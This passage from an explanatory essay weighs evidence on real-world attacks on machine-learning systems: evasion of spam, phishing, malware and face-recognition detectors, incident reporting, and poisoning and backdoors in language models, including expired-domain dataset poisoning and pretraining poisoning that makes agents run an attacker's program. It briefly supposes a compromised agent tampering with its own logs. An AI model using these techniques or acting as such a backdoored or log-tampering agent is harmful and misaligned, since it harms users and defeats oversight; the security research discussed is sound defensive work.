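The phishing case illustrates the first step. The altered logos fooled one classifier, but other components flagged the pages, so Norton's researchers could find the attack in the logs. If the pages had fooled every component, the system would have treated them as harmless. Fraud is easier to notice because money eventually goes missing, but the ID.me scheme still ran for over a year.

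Even when a firm notices that something is wrong, its staff may have no procedure for working out what happened. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, notes that existing incident-response frameworks largely do not cover model theft, manipulated inputs and attacks on a model's integrity, but that firms have established practices for data leaks. A firm that finds customer records online after an attack on its chatbot may therefore report a data breach and never mention the model.

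Finally, victims gain little by going public. Nearly all the organisations that MITRE credits with reporting the 18 incidents are security or technology companies, and the others are an open-source project and Ukraine's cyber-emergency team. None is a hospital, retailer or manufacturer. Nobody may be attacking the models in those sectors, but organisations there also have fewer people who could identify an attack and less to gain from announcing it.

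### Why counts run high

Security companies benefit from publishing demonstrations. Trend Micro advertised its own ATLAS case as "both rare and highly impactful" on a page that also promotes its security products. The company had found more than 8,000 badly configured stores of software packages on the internet, some containing AI models that an outsider could have replaced. The case is an exercise, so anyone who counts all 68 ATLAS entries as attacks will wrongly include it.

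Accidents can also look like attacks. One participant in Grosse and colleagues' survey described how a badly configured filter caused what looked like poisoning. A single family of malware became so common in the training data that the new model performed worse than the old one. In the VirusTotal incident, unusual numbers of one ransomware family also appeared in shared data. Investigators found that somebody had deliberately generated the variants with a tool, but they did not establish who did it or why. A researcher running a test could have produced the same pattern.

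The two biases don't cancel out. We can correct for demonstrations and accidents by reading the cases, as Raff and colleagues did, which reduces the ATLAS total from 68 to about nine, but we have no comparable way to correct for attacks that nobody noticed or reported.

### Comparison with ordinary software

Most known software vulnerabilities have never been seen in a real attack. Researchers and companies publish tens of thousands of them a year, and estimates of the share known to have been exploited are usually below 10%. Most demonstrated attacks on models have never been seen in the wild either, but that alone doesn't make machine learning security unusually academic.

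That share can't be meaningfully compared with the nine hostile cases among the 68 in ATLAS (13%), because ATLAS contains only a tiny selection of the attacks that researchers have demonstrated. Dividing the nine cases by the 13,697 entries in Carlini's list of papers on adversarial examples gives about 0.07%, which is no more meaningful, because a paper is not a vulnerability and many papers study defences. Ordinary software has a standard register of flaws, and security firms watch large numbers of networks for attempts to exploit them. Machine learning has nothing equivalent for most attacks on models.

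Firms patch their software even though the rate of exploitation is low. They usually start with the flaws that attackers are using, and fix many of the others in routine updates. Microsoft, for example, fixed EchoLeak, a weakness that let a malicious email extract company data through Copilot without the user clicking anything, although there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it. The case for fixing a flaw before it is known to have been exploited is strong when the fix is cheap and has few side effects, which is often true of a software patch but rarely of retraining a model to be robust.

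### Proposals for better reporting

Reporting has few common standards, so even known cases are hard to compare. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) proposed a taxonomy of AI security incidents to help people identify who was affected and which security measures to recommend. Pustozerova and colleagues extended this work to AI agents in 2026, with contributions from people in universities, companies and standards bodies.

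They still describe documented operational incidents as "relatively few", and say that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen passwords and compromised software suppliers to sophisticated attacks on models. They cite studies from 2023 and 2024 for this, not a new count. They also report that incidents involving agents are increasing. Both claims could be true, since a rapidly growing number can still be small, and planting instructions in a web page does not require sophistication.

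An agent can do damage through a long chain of steps, none of which looks wrong alone. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore want reports to include the agent's messages and reasoning, what it read from and wrote to memory, which tools it used, and on whose behalf it was acting. They also want reports to state how much freedom the agent was formally given and how much it had in practice. Investigators could then tell whether the cause was a faulty tool, a hijacked agent or a user's bad instruction.

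Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, which applies from August 2026, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. The EU has, however, postponed the main requirements for such systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The duty to report depends on whether harm has occurred, so a provider that discovers an attack before it causes any may not have to report it. The Act also requires firms to keep logs for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a slow attack could go unrecognised for longer than that.

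More detailed reports carry risks. An attacker might target a company to force it to disclose confidential information, or design an attack that the reporting scheme would miss. A compromised agent could tamper with its own logs. Companies may also stay silent to protect trade secrets. Pustozerova and colleagues cite European aviation as evidence that people will report if the rules are right. Its reporting system combines compulsory and voluntary reporting, removes identifying details and does not punish people for coming forward.

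Even a good reporting scheme would cover only attacks that somebody noticed. A firm can learn more about its own rate by having people check a random sample of its model's predictions, as Raff and colleagues recommend. If they check n predictions and find no attacks, the firm can be 95% confident that the true share is below 3/n. Checking 3,000 predictions would put the limit at 0.1%. A model that makes a million predictions a day could still face up to 1,000 attacks a day within that limit, and the limit holds only if the checkers would recognise an attack.

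## How do real attackers evade models, and does research study the same attacks?

People who evade models for money mostly use tricks that require no knowledge of machine learning. They misspell words, blur logos, or show a camera somebody else's face. Researchers mostly study attacks in which an algorithm computes a small change that will fool the model. The two kinds of attack call for different defences, so a firm has to know which kind it faces before it can decide what to neglect.

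### Spam filters

Spammers have been evading models for longer than anyone else, and their motive is simple, since many of them earn money for every person they send to a website. One early type of filter learns how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail, turns this into a score for the word, and adds up the scores in a message:

score = ln(P(spam) / P(legitimate)) + Σ ln(P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate))

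The first term reflects how common spam is overall, and the filter blocks any message with a total above zero. Suppose spam and legitimate mail are equally common, so the first term is zero. "Lottery" is 20 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, so it scores 3.0, and "winner" is 10 times as common, so it scores 2.3. A message with both words scores 5.3, and the filter blocks it. The spammer then adds eight words that are twice as common in legitimate mail, such as "meeting" and "attached". Each scores −0.7, so the total falls to about −0.2 and the message gets through.

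Spammers can get past a filter by adding words that are common in legitimate email, which researchers call the "good word" attack. In 2005 Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek tested it on two types of filter and found that adding 150 words or fewer got half of the blocked spam through. A spammer who could send test messages to the filter needed to add only 30 words. Neither version requires a learning algorithm, and a list of ordinary business words is a good place to start.

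Spammers also disguise words that would identify their messages as spam. The antivirus company Bitdefender describes scams that offer to tell "Faceb00k" users who "v1ewed" their profile, and others that reorder a familiar phrase so it no longer matches earlier spam.

According to a textbook chapter, *Spam and Online Fraud*, an estimated 45.6% of the hundreds of billions of emails sent each day are spam, and Facebook removed 730 million pieces of spam in three months of 2024. These figures count spam, not successful evasions. They still show that a general base rate can badly mislead the operator of a spam filter, who should expect a large share of the filter's inputs to come from people who want it to fail.

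### Malware scanners

The best-known evasion of a commercial malware scanner works much like the good word attack. In 2019, researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber studied Cylance's antivirus software, which used a model to score files. They found that adding text from a popular video game to the end of a malicious file could make the model score it as harmless. The added text didn't change what the malware did.

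The researchers found the weakness by reverse engineering the product to see what it scored favorably. They did not use an algorithm to compute the change needed to evade it. They gained publicity, but the case is not evidence that criminals used the trick.

### Face recognition

Criminals certainly profited from the Chinese tax-office fraud, one of Raff and colleagues' eight cases. The two fraudsters, surnamed Wu and Zhou, began in 2018, according to ID Tech Wire. They bought photographs of faces on the black market and issued fake invoices through a shell company. The system checked for a live person in front of the camera, so the fraudsters animated the photographs. The faces nodded, blinked and opened their mouths, according to Biometric Update's *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China*.

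Biometric Update also says that the pair netted 500 million yuan, about $76 million. But the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* gives that figure as the value of the invoices, and says only that the group made "millions of yuan". The profit was probably far smaller than 500 million yuan, since a buyer has no reason to pay the full face value of a fake invoice.

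A more recent case required even less skill. According to the OECD's *AI Deepfake Technology Used in Bank Fraud Scheme in China* (2026), a university student in Changsha bought AI tools for forging faces and worked with fraud and money-laundering groups to steal more than 50,000 yuan through payment platforms. A court sent the student to prison.

The student's tools used machine learning to produce a convincing face, not to find errors in the face-recognition model. In both cases the model arguably identified the face correctly, but the system failed because it accepted a video as a live person. A better test for a live person might have helped, but training the model to resist small pixel changes would not have.

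### "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) makes the fullest argument that these cases are typical. An attacker who fools a model by slightly altering an image can use gradients to calculate which way to change each pixel. The paper grew out of a seminar on machine-learning security in July 2022, where people from industry kept telling academics that "real attackers guess". Its six authors include researchers from Meta, Norton and the AI security company Robust Intelligence.

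The researchers searched the AI Incident Database for a real incident caused by adversarial examples or gradient computations and found none. They then turned to three case studies from industry.

Facebook's spam detector has four layers, each of which combines machine learning with other methods. The upper layers stop attacks that depend on volume, including attempts to probe the system with many queries. Few events reach the bottom layer, where deep learning (the use of large neural networks) is most useful. The system also combines evidence from several layers and delays its response, so a spammer whose post disappears may not know which layer caught it, or even that a model was involved. The spammer therefore lacks the feedback that many black-box attacks need.

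**A commercial phishing detector.** Phishers build copies of well-known websites to collect passwords and card numbers. A cybersecurity company gave the researchers data from a detector that uses deep learning to recognise such copies. In July 2022 alone, about 9,000 phishing pages left the detector uncertain, so human experts had to examine them. The great majority were simply unlike anything in the training data. The researchers selected 100 of the others and tried to work out how each had confused the detector. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, reprint the counts:

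| Apparent trick | Pages (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Multiple forms or images | 10 |
| Background patterns | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages used more than one trick. Anyone with basic image-editing software could use all of these tricks, and phishers have known similar ones for decades.

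The evidence has two weaknesses. Two researchers inferred the tricks from the pages, and only the phishers know whether a blurred logo was a tactic or a poor copy. Yuan and colleagues also describe the pages as having bypassed the detector, but Apruzzese and colleagues said in their own presentation that the detector could not classify the pages confidently and passed them to experts. If so, the phishers may have gained only some extra time online, while the company had to pay people to check about 300 pages a day.

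In a 2021 competition, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector using as few queries as possible, without seeing how it worked. The winners needed 320 queries but submitted their solution last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the number of queries is a poor measure of the effort an attack takes, because saving queries can take a lot of time.

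The winners submitted late, but they may have started later rather than worked longer. Still, saving queries isn't worth more than a few minutes of an attacker's time here. If a query costs one cent and the attacker's time is worth $30 an hour, the 288 queries that the winners saved were worth $2.88, or less than six minutes of work.

None of this proves that attackers never compute gradients. We can't tell from an altered logo how somebody chose the alteration, and Apruzzese and colleagues say on their poster that perhaps real attackers do compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) says there is still no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade systems that look for intruders in network traffic. Outsiders can't usually query these systems, and many features of network traffic depend on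 each other, so an attacker can't change one alone. Microsoft's red team has also reported that breaking the company's AI products doesn't require gradients.

### Crude evasion works on people too

A phishing page has to fool a person as well as a detector. If the changes that get it past the detector also alert the victim, evasion is less of a threat than detection rates suggest. Yuan and colleagues tested this with 470 people in the United States. Half judged a mix of legitimate sites and ordinary phishing pages. The other half judged legitimate sites, phishing pages the researchers had altered to evade their own detector, and some of the 100 pages from the commercial detector.

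Three of the researchers' four alterations fooled people about as often as ordinary phishing pages did. The fourth, adding typing errors, led participants to identify at least 83% of the pages as phishing. When the alteration was a strip of images at the bottom of the page, participants caught 58% of the pages if the whole page fitted on the screen, but only 27% if they had to scroll down to see the images. The real phishers' pages were easier to spot than ordinary phishing pages, so crude evasion probably loses phishers some victims. It can still be worthwhile, because a page that the detector blocks has no victims. All the participants knew they were looking for phishing, so people who are just trying to log in would probably do worse.

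*Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger collection of pages. It tested seven published detectors on up to 451,514 real phishing pages, then examined a random 1,000 misses from each of six detectors. Four of the six recognise logos. About 60% of the sampled misses from these four had an obvious difference, such as a missing logo, a new colour or added text. In the other 40%, the logo looked much like the real one, and the page doesn't show whether a phisher computed the small differences or introduced them by accident.

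Even the obvious differences weren't all deliberate. More than a tenth of the four detectors' misses involved logos the brand no longer used, which a phisher could easily have copied from an old page without thinking about detectors. This kind of failure is easy to fix. When Ji and colleagues added 103 images to a reference list of 3,064 logos, one detector went from catching 74% of the phishing pages for brands it knew to catching 88%. It caught about 42,000 more pages without any training against adversarial examples.

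Some phishers keep the phishing content from reaching the model. *Towards Web Phishing Detection Limitations and Mitigation* (2022) describes pages that show harmless content until a visitor interacts with them, and others that hide behind a test that checks whether the visitor is human. The detector therefore receives an empty or harmless page, and may classify it correctly. Other phishers build their pages with legitimate services such as Google Sites, so that the code closely resembles that of harmless pages.

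### What researchers study instead

Research on computed attacks keeps growing. Adding Waseda University's count to Carlini's original list gives about 16,500 papers on adversarial examples by September 2026, with about eight new ones appearing each day.

Adversarial machine learning takes up less of mainstream security research than these totals suggest. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 1,549 papers published at the four leading academic security conferences from 2019 to 2021, and only 88 (6%) were about it. Of those 88, 78 considered only deep learning, although working systems such as Facebook's also use simpler kinds of model. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and those three counted expenses such as computing but not people's time. Papers on attacks usually measured queries instead, and papers on defences measured lost performance. Only half of the 88 released their code.

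The researchers also found that papers use the same terms for different attackers. One paper's white-box attacker knows the training data, while another's knows the model but not the data. Some "black-box" attackers know nothing about the target and have no similar data, but others start with ready-made models trained for the same task. So a firm that reads about a successful black-box attack can't tell from the label whether an outsider could carry it out against its system.

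Apruzzese and colleagues propose four changes:

- Threat models should describe the whole system, because an attacker wants to steal money or passwords and has no interest in fooling a model for its own sake.
- They should include what the attack and the defence cost, including human labour.
- Companies should make it easier for academics to study real systems, for example by paying for reported weaknesses or publishing diagrams of how a system fits together.
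- Researchers should release their code, in a culture that treats mistakes as something to learn from.

The second proposal bears most directly on neglect. It implies that a defence can be worth having even if it only stops attackers with limited knowledge, since they are more common. A researcher who breaks that defence with full access to the model shows that it isn't perfect, but it may still be good enough for the firm.

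Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, has argued that computing an adversarial example is easy, and that it is much harder to build a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving a recognisable mark on all of them. This would explain why criminals ignore a technique that a graduate student can run. It also means that they could adopt the technique if such tools became easier to build, for instance because AI wrote the code.

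### Do the studied attacks fit real systems?

An attack can be rare because nobody wants to carry it out, or because nobody outside the firm has the access it requires. To investigate access, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who worked with AI for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. They asked each participant what an outsider could see or change in one of their projects, and compared the answers with the assumptions behind the six most studied attacks. One of the six, attribute inference, uses a model's parameters to work out general properties of its training data.

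| Attack | Access an outsider needs | Projects that allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Training data and inputs | 4.7% |
| Evasion, white-box | Model and inputs | 4.1% |
| Evasion, black-box | Inputs | 34.6% |
| Model extraction | Inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Inputs and outputs | 37.3% |
| Attribute inference | Model parameters | 4.8% |

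Every attack was possible somewhere, so none is purely academic. Still, an outsider was about eight times as likely to have the access needed for black-box evasion as for white-box evasion, which supports Raff and colleagues' judgement that only black-box evasion is realistic for the average firm. The percentages are probably somewhat low because the calculations include the quarter of participants who skipped at least one question about access. The row for poisoning covers only direct access to the final training data, not data that a firm collects from public sources.

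Grosse and colleagues conclude that studies often give the attacker too much access. Poisoning studies, for example, usually let the attacker alter 10–30% of the training data. Of the 11 published black-box evasion attacks they compared, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of participants set their query limit in that range. Most allowed no queries, allowed fewer than 100, or set no limit.

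This comparison exaggerates the mismatch, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows a million. In total, about 29% of the systems allowed at least 100 queries. So the typical published attack needs more queries than most of these systems allow, but a substantial minority allow enough.

Grosse and colleagues suggest that the small share of vulnerable systems may partly explain why their earlier survey found so few incidents. This is plausible for white-box attacks but less so for black-box evasion, since outsiders could send inputs to more than a third of the systems. For those systems, it seems more likely that attackers lacked a motive or had easier methods, and that some attacks went unnoticed.

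The survey also found no significant link between participants' knowledge of AI security and how much access outsiders had. Grosse and colleagues suspect that business models or the type of application matter more. If so, many firms are protected by decisions they made for other reasons. A firm may be right to ignore evasion while only its own staff can query its model, but a commercial decision to offer the model to customers could end that protection.

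Participants could report access only through channels they knew about, and most worked in Europe or North America. Recruitment ended in July 2023, so we can learn little from their answers about the AI agents that firms have adopted since.

### An optimised attack on Gmail

Gmail provides the best test of whether a computed attack can work on a large real system. Google first quickly checks attachments for known malware. A model called Magika then helps to identify each file's type and send it to a suitable scanner, such as one for PDFs. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, realised that they didn't have to fool the right scanner if they could get Magika to send the file to the wrong one.

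The researchers worked at Google and Google DeepMind, but everyone had the same white-box access because Google had published Magika's code and parameters, and Gmail used the same version. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, taken from the beginning, middle and end. The researchers' algorithm used the gradient to find the most influential of these bytes, tried different values, kept the change that most increased the model's error, and repeated. They restricted it to bytes they could alter without breaking the file, such as those in comments. With 13 bytes changed, Magika misidentified 90% of files across seven common formats.

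The 90% success rate is against Magika, not Gmail. To test the whole system, the researchers got Gmail's permission and sent a malicious PDF to their own account. They chose a file that popular antivirus scanners had not detected. They also had to disguise it from older tools that identify file types, and remove ".pdf" from its name, because Gmail otherwise sent it straight to the PDF scanner. The altered file was delivered, and would open normally on a version of Ubuntu, a Linux operating system. On other systems, the attacker might have to persuade the victim to add ".pdf" back to the name. The test showed that the attack was possible, but one delivered file isn't enough to estimate how often it would succeed.

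Nasr and colleagues argue that a real attacker should prefer an optimised attack here, because writing malware that a specialised scanner can't recognise is laborious. Their argument is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't settle it. They measured difficulty by the number of bytes changed, and they acknowledge that criminals have no reason to keep that number small. Nobody looks at the bytes of a PDF, so a criminal could change a thousand of them. They also didn't compare the labour of an optimised attack with that of ordinary methods for hiding malware, and few criminal groups have a team of ten specialists.

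The defence was also much simpler than making the model robust, which the researchers tried and abandoned because it reduced accuracy. Retraining Magika with a different random starting point, and keeping the new parameters secret, cut the success rate of an attack with ten changed bytes from 90% to 35%. But an attacker could regain most of that success by training several substitute models and fooling all of them at once. So the researchers added a light form of encryption, which uses a secret key to scramble the bytes before they reach the model. Even an attacker with hundreds of substitute models then succeeded only 20% of the time after changing 50 bytes. The encryption takes less than a millionth of a second per file, and Google has put it into Gmail.

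An attacker who obtained the key or could change a very large number of bytes could still get past this defence. The researchers only wanted Magika to stop being the weakest part of the system.

### Does crude evasion make neglect safe?

Even if real attackers don't use the methods in the research papers, firms can't safely ignore evasion, because their expected loss depends on the probability and cost of all successful attacks, however simple. The bank loses the same amount whether the fraudster used a bought video or a gradient-based attack. Simple methods may even make attacks more likely, since far more people can use them. *Spam and Online Fraud* notes that when people can make money from a type of abuse, the number who attempt it rises by orders of magnitude.

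The evidence does support the narrower conclusion that a firm that declines to train a robust model avoids the cost of that training and gives up protection only against a kind of attack that criminals rarely seem to use. The firm still has to deal with attackers who use misspelt words, outdated logos and animated photographs. The remedies are often outside the model. At a 2015 event for people who fight spam, according to Facebook's recap, one speaker advised that changing the product is often better than building a spam classifier.

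Strengthening the model can also be a waste if attackers still have another way in. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that an attacker chooses the cheapest method that achieves the goal. Suppose a fraudster can fool a bank's face check for $500 or bribe a call-centre worker for $800, and expects to steal $2,000 either way. If the bank spends heavily on the face check and raises the cost of fooling it to $5,000, the fraudster bribes the worker instead. The bank has made the fraud only $300 more expensive, and still loses $2,000. It would have to raise the cost of both methods above $2,000 to make the fraud unprofitable.

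The same reasoning can also be an argument against neglect. If the bank fixes the call centre and adds a good test for live faces, an optimised attack on the model may become the easiest one left. Attackers' current preference for crude methods is therefore weak evidence of what they would do after a firm had blocked those methods. Strong model defences can't explain that preference, since hardly any of the firms in the interviews had them.

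Displacement can also move the harm to somebody else. If a fraudster gives up on one bank and robs another, the first bank's spending was worthwhile for that bank, but customers as a whole may be no safer. This is economic reasoning, and Apruzzese and colleagues' case studies don't measure how often attackers switch methods or targets. A firm could get some evidence by checking its own records to see whether total fraud falls after it improves a model or just moves to another channel.

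## Has anyone poisoned a model for gain?

Spammers and fraudsters have profited from evasion for years, but there is no comparable record for poisoning. People have misled systems that learn from their users, sometimes for money. However, there is no well-documented case of anyone planting a hidden behaviour in a model through its training data and profiting from it.

### Four things that people call poisoning

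Some systems keep learning from the people who use them, so any user can teach them something bad. The chatbot Tay is the most famous example. Microsoft was embarrassed and took it offline within a day, but nobody seems to have made money from the attack.

Spammers have a stronger motive. Gmail's filter learns partly from users' reports, so a spammer with many accounts can report spam as legitimate mail. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) mentions attempts to gradually shift what Gmail classifies as spam, but doesn't say how much extra spam got through. This is probably the clearest case of attempted poisoning for gain. The data labellers in Grosse and colleagues' survey who spoiled their work to protect their jobs also had something to gain.

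A second kind of attack hides malicious code in a model file. Some file formats let a model include code that runs when somebody loads or uses the model. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) demonstrates this with a test model that opened a command shell, which an attacker could use to control the computer. Reese and colleagues cite a 2024 news report of about 100 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that could run malicious code. That count doesn't show how many people loaded the files or what they lost. The attack targets the computer, and the model's answers may be normal, so this is closer to ordinary malware than to poisoning.

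Third, people publish content in the hope that chatbots will repeat it. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that republish propaganda in dozens of languages. In March 2025 the company NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. Other researchers, using different questions, later found a much lower rate. The harm so far consists of false answers, and nobody has established how many people they misled. It is also unclear how much of this involves training, because many chatbots search the web before they answer and can repeat an article that was never in their training data.

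The fourth kind is poisoning in the strict sense, which plants a behaviour the attacker has chosen in the model itself. Nearly all the publicly known examples are demonstrations. In 2023 the company Mithril Security altered an open language model to spread false information, then uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name easily mistaken for the original developer's. The company edited the model's parameters directly, without changing any training data.

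The closest thing to a hostile case may be an incident at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, where an intern allegedly sabotaged the training of the company's models by tampering with code. ByteDance reportedly sought $1.1 million in damages. Little is known about the incident, and there is no sign that the intern planted a trigger or made a profit.

### What TrojAI found

In 2019, IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, announced TrojAI, a programme to find backdoors in finished models. IARPA chose finished models because many organisations get their models from others and never see the training data. Reese and colleagues wrote the programme's final report.

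The programme worked as a series of contests. Test teams led by NIST trained models, some clean and some with backdoors. Research teams then submitted detectors, which NIST ran on models the researchers had not seen. The contests began with image classifiers in 2020 and included language models by 2024.

The teams settled on two main methods. One looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters, which is fast but works less well as models grow. The other works backwards from the model's behaviour to search for an input that triggers a backdoor. This was arguably more successful, but it takes much more computing power.

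The programme also ran its detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems. Reese and colleagues conclude that "hidden triggers are not currently being seen in the wild", but in their summary of the result they do not name the models or say how many there were. They also studied triggers in versions of two well-known public models, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma 2, but researchers had planted those triggers.

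A clean scan is less reassuring if the detectors can miss some poisoned models. In one contest on language models, where every trigger worked more than 95% of the time, the best detectors from four teams separated clean and poisoned models perfectly. When the testers tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. In a similar test on question-answering models, most detectors lost very little accuracy, so unreliable triggers are not always harder to find.

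Clean models can also look poisoned. If most cows in a model's training images stand on grass, the model may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and a detector can mistake that shortcut for a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues list models with more than seven billion parameters among the areas the programme did not cover properly, and today's leading models are far larger. Outsiders also can't run these detectors on commercial models whose parameters are secret. The scans are therefore decent evidence that crude backdoors are not widespread in small public models, but they provide little evidence about the models most people use.

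### Buying part of a dataset

Research on poisoning long assumed that the attacker could change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways an attacker could do it.

The first attack works because many large image datasets are only lists of links and captions. Anyone training on one has to download the images from the original websites. Some of those websites' domain names have expired, so an attacker can buy them and serve different images. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten datasets they studied. Earlier experiments had planted backdoors by poisoning 0.01% of a dataset or less, though some of them assumed that the attacker could also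 change the captions, which buying a domain doesn't allow.

The second way targets the copies of Wikipedia that developers download for training. Wikipedia makes these copies on a schedule and goes through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can change an article just before Wikipedia copies it. Volunteers usually undo vandalism on the live page within minutes, but the false version stays in the copy.

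Carlini and colleagues checked whether anybody was using the expired-domain attack and concluded that nobody was. They also knew of no real poisoning of a web-scale dataset. After they warned the maintainers, six of the ten datasets gained a defence based on cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of each file. If an image has changed since the maintainers listed it, its fingerprint no longer matches and the downloader can discard it. This check takes little effort, but it also throws out images that a website has merely resized or compressed.

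### 250 documents

If attackers always needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, larger models would be safer, because even 0.01% is difficult to control when a model trains on trillions of words. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether attackers need a fixed percentage, in the largest experiment of its kind at the time. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data.

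Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase, and then a string of random tokens (words or parts of words). The aim was to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. This worked at every model size with 250 documents, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. That model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect it.

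The planted behaviour was a nuisance that an attacker could not easily profit from. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether it would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant. In a separate experiment, they taught an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. They also put the documents into the training data themselves, so they didn't show that an outsider could do so.

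The number 250 is not fixed either. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports experiments in which a model's sensitivity to poisoning depended on its size and how far its training had progressed.

### Getting the documents in

Two papers from 2026 address the gaps that Souly and colleagues left. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted under a web page would end up in training data. They multiplied three probabilities:

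0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About 3.4% of the sampled pages had comments. When the researchers replaced those comments with their own text in stored copies of the pages, 71.9% of the replacements survived conversion to plain text. Of the pages with surviving comments, about 5.5% passed the filters that the makers of one open dataset use to remove junk. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the dataset would have to try about 190,000 pages, of which roughly 6,500 would have a comment section. A spammer with automated tools could easily do that.

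This probably overstates how easy the attack is. Graf and colleagues did not post anything on real websites, where spam protection would have blocked some of the comments. Their comments averaged fewer than 40 words, whereas the documents in the 250-document experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments might not be enough. Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims they had planted in ordinary prose.

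They also tested whether such comments could change a model's preferences, for example by making it favour Citroën over Renault. When comments made up 0.1% of the training data, their largest model chose the attacker's favourite 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After the usual training on instructions and conversations, the difference shrank to less than three points, so a company that tried to advertise this way might gain very little.

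### From gibberish to commands

A hidden command could be worth much more than a slight preference for a car. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained language models from scratch and turned them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. They poisoned only the first stage of training, on web text, to try to make the agents download and run a program from the attacker's website. The attacker could replace that program at any time, so one fixed command would give lasting control over what the agents ran.

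The most effective poison was a set of ordinary-looking technical documents, such as notes on software changes, which stated that a certain situation called for the command. Documents that showed an agent obeying the trigger worked less well. Hu and colleagues tried two triggers. One was a rare string of symbols, which the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which might occur naturally on Anthropic's own computers. The table shows how often each trigger worked after all the training, with 0.1% of the web text poisoned.

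| Parameters | File path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures make the attack look more reliable than it is, because Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 tries at each task and counted a success if it ran the command at least once. A 92.7% success rate by this measure could mean a rate as low as 8% per try. That may be enough for an attacker who needs to get into a company's network only once.

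The amount of poison needed is a bigger obstacle. The attacker needed about 500,000 documents to poison 0.1% of the training data. If Graf and colleagues' estimates applied to these documents, planting them through comments would take roughly 13 million successful posts. With only 2,500 documents, the rare string still worked on 1.4% of tasks, but that result comes from a single training run.

So 250 documents may be enough to make a model produce gibberish, but nobody has shown that so few can plant a reliable and profitable behaviour that survives later training. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable, while Graf and colleagues found that the poison had less effect on larger models after later training. The two groups planted different behaviours and trained their models differently, so we can't tell which pattern would hold for a leading commercial model.

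### Is the chance still close to zero?

In 2023 Raff and colleagues put the probability of poisoning at approximately zero for the average firm, whatever the attacker knew about the model. They looked for real cases in which the attacker had little or partial knowledge of the model and found none. They also argued that an attacker who had to change a lot of data would do better to put the effort elsewhere.

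Their advice assumes that a firm controls its data. The firm should know who labels its examples and how, sign each example and label, and go back to an older version if something goes wrong. An attacker could still tamper with an example before the firm signs it, or get a job as a labeller, but could then affect only new data. Grosse and colleagues' 2023 survey found that outsiders can rarely alter a firm's training data directly. The advice is convincing for a bank that trains a model on its own loan records.

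The argument is much less convincing for data from the web. A signature proves that a document has not changed since the developer collected it, but a poisoned web page was poisoned before then. Nobody can vet billions of authors the way a firm might vet its labellers. The developer could use only data from before poisoning became a public threat, but the resulting model would contain no information about recent events.

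Most firms don't train language models from scratch, but a firm that uses another company's model also gets any backdoor in it, and has no training data to check. What matters for such a firm is the chance that somebody has poisoned the supplier's data. The experiments don't measure that chance, but they do show that a firm can't call it close to zero by assuming that outsiders have no access to the data.

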